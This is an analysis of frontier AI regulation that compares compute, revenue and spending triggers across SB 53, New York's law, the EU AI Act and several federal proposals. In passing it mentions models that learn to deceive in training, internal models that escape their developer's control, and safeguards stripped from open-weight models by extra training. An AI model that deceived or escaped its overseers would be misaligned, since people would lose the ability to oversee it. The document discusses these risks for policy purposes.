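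Supporters of AI laws triggered by the developer's size or identity are wary of regulating uses of AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made many companies assess the effects of AI systems that influenced decisions such as hiring. Even advertising a job on social media might have required an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) considers it as important to manage risks in the industries that use AI as to manage those of frontier models. The better place to act depends on the risk. A hospital knows more than a developer about how a wrong answer could hurt a patient, but it is unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

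### Spending, revenue and compute

California's SB 53 adds a test of the company's size to its compute threshold. Its strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters:

| Company | AI research spending | Revenue | Largest training run | SB 53 | $1 billion spending trigger |
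|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with nothing to sell yet | $2 billion | None | 2 × 10²⁶ | Basic duties | Applies |
| Developer with efficient methods | $3 billion | $5 billion | 6 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Applies |
| Retailer that trains one large model | $300 million | $50 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | All duties | Does not apply |

A revenue test treats an AI developer with little revenue as small, however much investors give it to spend. For example, when Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, it said that its first product would be a safe superintelligent system and that it would do nothing else until it had built one.

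Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which makes the case of the developer with efficient methods more pressing. A spending trigger would cover all of a company's models, whatever their training compute. This is the strongest argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, and the evidence for it is much better now than when they wrote.

New York's law originally had a threshold based on training cost instead of revenue. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the March 2026 amendments replaced the law's $100 million cost floor and its coverage of distilled models with California's language. Removing the floor broadened the law. With the floor in place, a run of 10²⁶ operations would escape the law if the price of an H100 fell to $1.40 an hour, because the run would then cost only $98 million. But the amendments also removed distilled models,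 which narrowed the law and probably mattered more.

A spending threshold would need updating too, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to happen less often than with a compute threshold. If a company spent $200 million on AI research in 2025 and doubles its budget every year, it will pass $1 billion in 2028 without necessarily getting closer to the frontier. The amount a developer has spent also depends on the accounting method. If it buys $3 billion of chips, it has spent $3 billion this year if the law counts cash, but only $600 million if the law spreads the cost over five years.

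### Four developers under current law

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so one column can stand for all of them, though only California's is already in force:

| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company with a capable distilled model | No duties | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models | Does not apply |
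| Foreign company that publishes a model above 10²⁶ | Apply, but hard to enforce | Applies, including systemic-risk duties | Applies if it spends enough |
| Subsidiary that trains a model above 10²⁶ | Apply, counting the group's revenue | Applies if it offers the model in the EU | Depends on whether the law counts the group |
| Large developer that keeps its best model internal | Safety plan and incident reports, but no release report | Unclear | Applies |

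Suppose the small company uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model and another 1 × 10²⁴ to generate the larger model's answers. The total is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the states'. If the company offers the model in Europe, it must document the model and publish a summary of the training data, but it does not have to assess systemic risks unless the European Commission designates the model. New York's original law probably would not have applied to the company either. It covered distilled models but placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models.

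When a foreign company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and run the model. If people in California can use it, SB 53 applies. But the state can seek at most $1 million per violation, and would struggle to collect it from a company with no American assets. Many such models also fall below the thresholds, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) points out that safety proposals often assume that one company controls how people get and use its product. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it from people who already have a copy. Someone who strips out its safeguards with a little extra training does not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because they have used too little computing power themselves. Regulators who can identify the original developer may therefore still know little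 about who is running the model or how they have changed it.

A company cannot avoid California's revenue test by putting its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales, because the law adds up the revenue of the whole group. But the law does not add up the group's compute in the same way, so two subsidiaries that take turns training one model might both fall outside it, as two unrelated companies might.

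The sample wording for the $1 billion trigger has a similar gap because it refers to a single "individual or entity". Three sister companies could each spend $600 million without any crossing the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. A company could not stay below the threshold by hiring an independent contractor, because its payments to the contractor would count as its own spending. The contractor would have no duties unless it crossed the threshold itself.

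In California, a large developer that keeps its best model internal must still address the risks of internal use in its safety plan and, by default, send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. It does not have to publish a report on the model until it makes the model available to others. The EU's act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. However, its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to its duties, so it is arguable whether the act covers such a model if it never leaves the company.

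Delaying a release to avoid a report would make little commercial sense, but developers have other reasons to keep models internal, such as research use or concern about misuse. The gap matters because an internal model can still escape its developer's control or attack other companies' systems.

### The federal proposals

Members of Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026, none of them law, and Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own:

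| Proposal | Whom it targets | When the checks happen | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | All frontier developers, with extra duties for "large" and "very large" ones | A report on each new model, plus audits | Outside auditors |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release | Independent organisations, with government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
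| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Periodically | Evaluators that certify themselves |

The July version of FRONTIER is the most explicit about company size. FAI, an American think tank, explains that every frontier developer would have to report on its new models. A large developer would also need an outside auditor to certify that it followed its own safety plan, while a very large one would need a licensed organisation to judge whether its practices were good enough. This is a sensible way to avoid burdening small companies, but a small developer with a dangerous model would face the lightest checks.

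Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval to release an advanced model. A developer could avoid MONITOR's main check by using its model only internally, although all three bills would let the government block dangerous models.

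The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would close that gap by having models tested before internal use too. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations had asked Senate leaders for this in September. Under the act, the government could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. These rules would cover the company's whole research programme, so they would be closer to entity-based regulation than model-by-model testing is. Most of the act would take 18 months to come into effect. In the meantime, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

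Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government much less power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Unlike MONITOR's approval requirement, this power would also apply to internal models.

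In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm of stopping the model. In the MetLife case, financial regulators designated the company first and a court reviewed the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could act, which could take too long if the danger were imminent.

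Anthropic had reason to want limits on government discretion. Over the summer, export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models after what Politico described as a hurried series of phone calls between officials and company executives. A written test would protect a developer from being singled out like this, even if it were less demanding than the one in the draft.

The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Life insurers that shop for generous private ratings have a similar incentive. The draft would bar payments that depend on an evaluation's results, but an evaluator could still hope that a lenient report would bring repeat business.

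The bills also differ over state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft of FRONTIER the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state AI laws. The July bill and Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

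AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI and its allies also want binding safety standards, since companies could otherwise choose the standards outsiders judge them by. With transparency rules alone, regulators can see which standards companies have chosen but cannot require better ones.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

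Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI services are more like the bank's products because attackers keep finding new ways to trick a model after its release, and a fault can spread if the developer uses a flawed model to build or monitor others. Borio and his co-authors likewise favoured entity-based rules in finance where danger comes from a combination of activities.

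Others have borrowed more practical ideas from finance. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to accounting firms. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use.

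The comparison is weaker for size. A lender with $50 million of loans can lose at most about $50 million on them, so regulators can usually leave it alone. The harm from a small developer's model has no such limit. If the model helped someone make a biological weapon, the damage could be thousands of times the developer's budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

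Smaller developers also depend on large companies differently from the way conduits depended on banks. Conduits needed guarantees from their sponsoring banks for as long as they operated, so regulators could reach them through those banks.

Rules for a large developer also reach businesses that run their products on its model through its servers, because the developer can monitor those products or cut them off. A start-up that rents chips from a cloud company depends on its supplier too, at least until training ends, and regulators could require the supplier to report large customers.

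But a company that distils a large developer's model needs access to it only while collecting its answers. The large developer cannot switch off the model that the company then trains on those answers. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own computer needs no continuing support from anyone. If either model causes harm, the victims bear the loss, whereas a conduit's sponsor had to take back the conduit's bad loans. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which could shift some of the loss back to whoever built the model. It would do much less to deter a developer with few assets or one beyond the reach of American courts.
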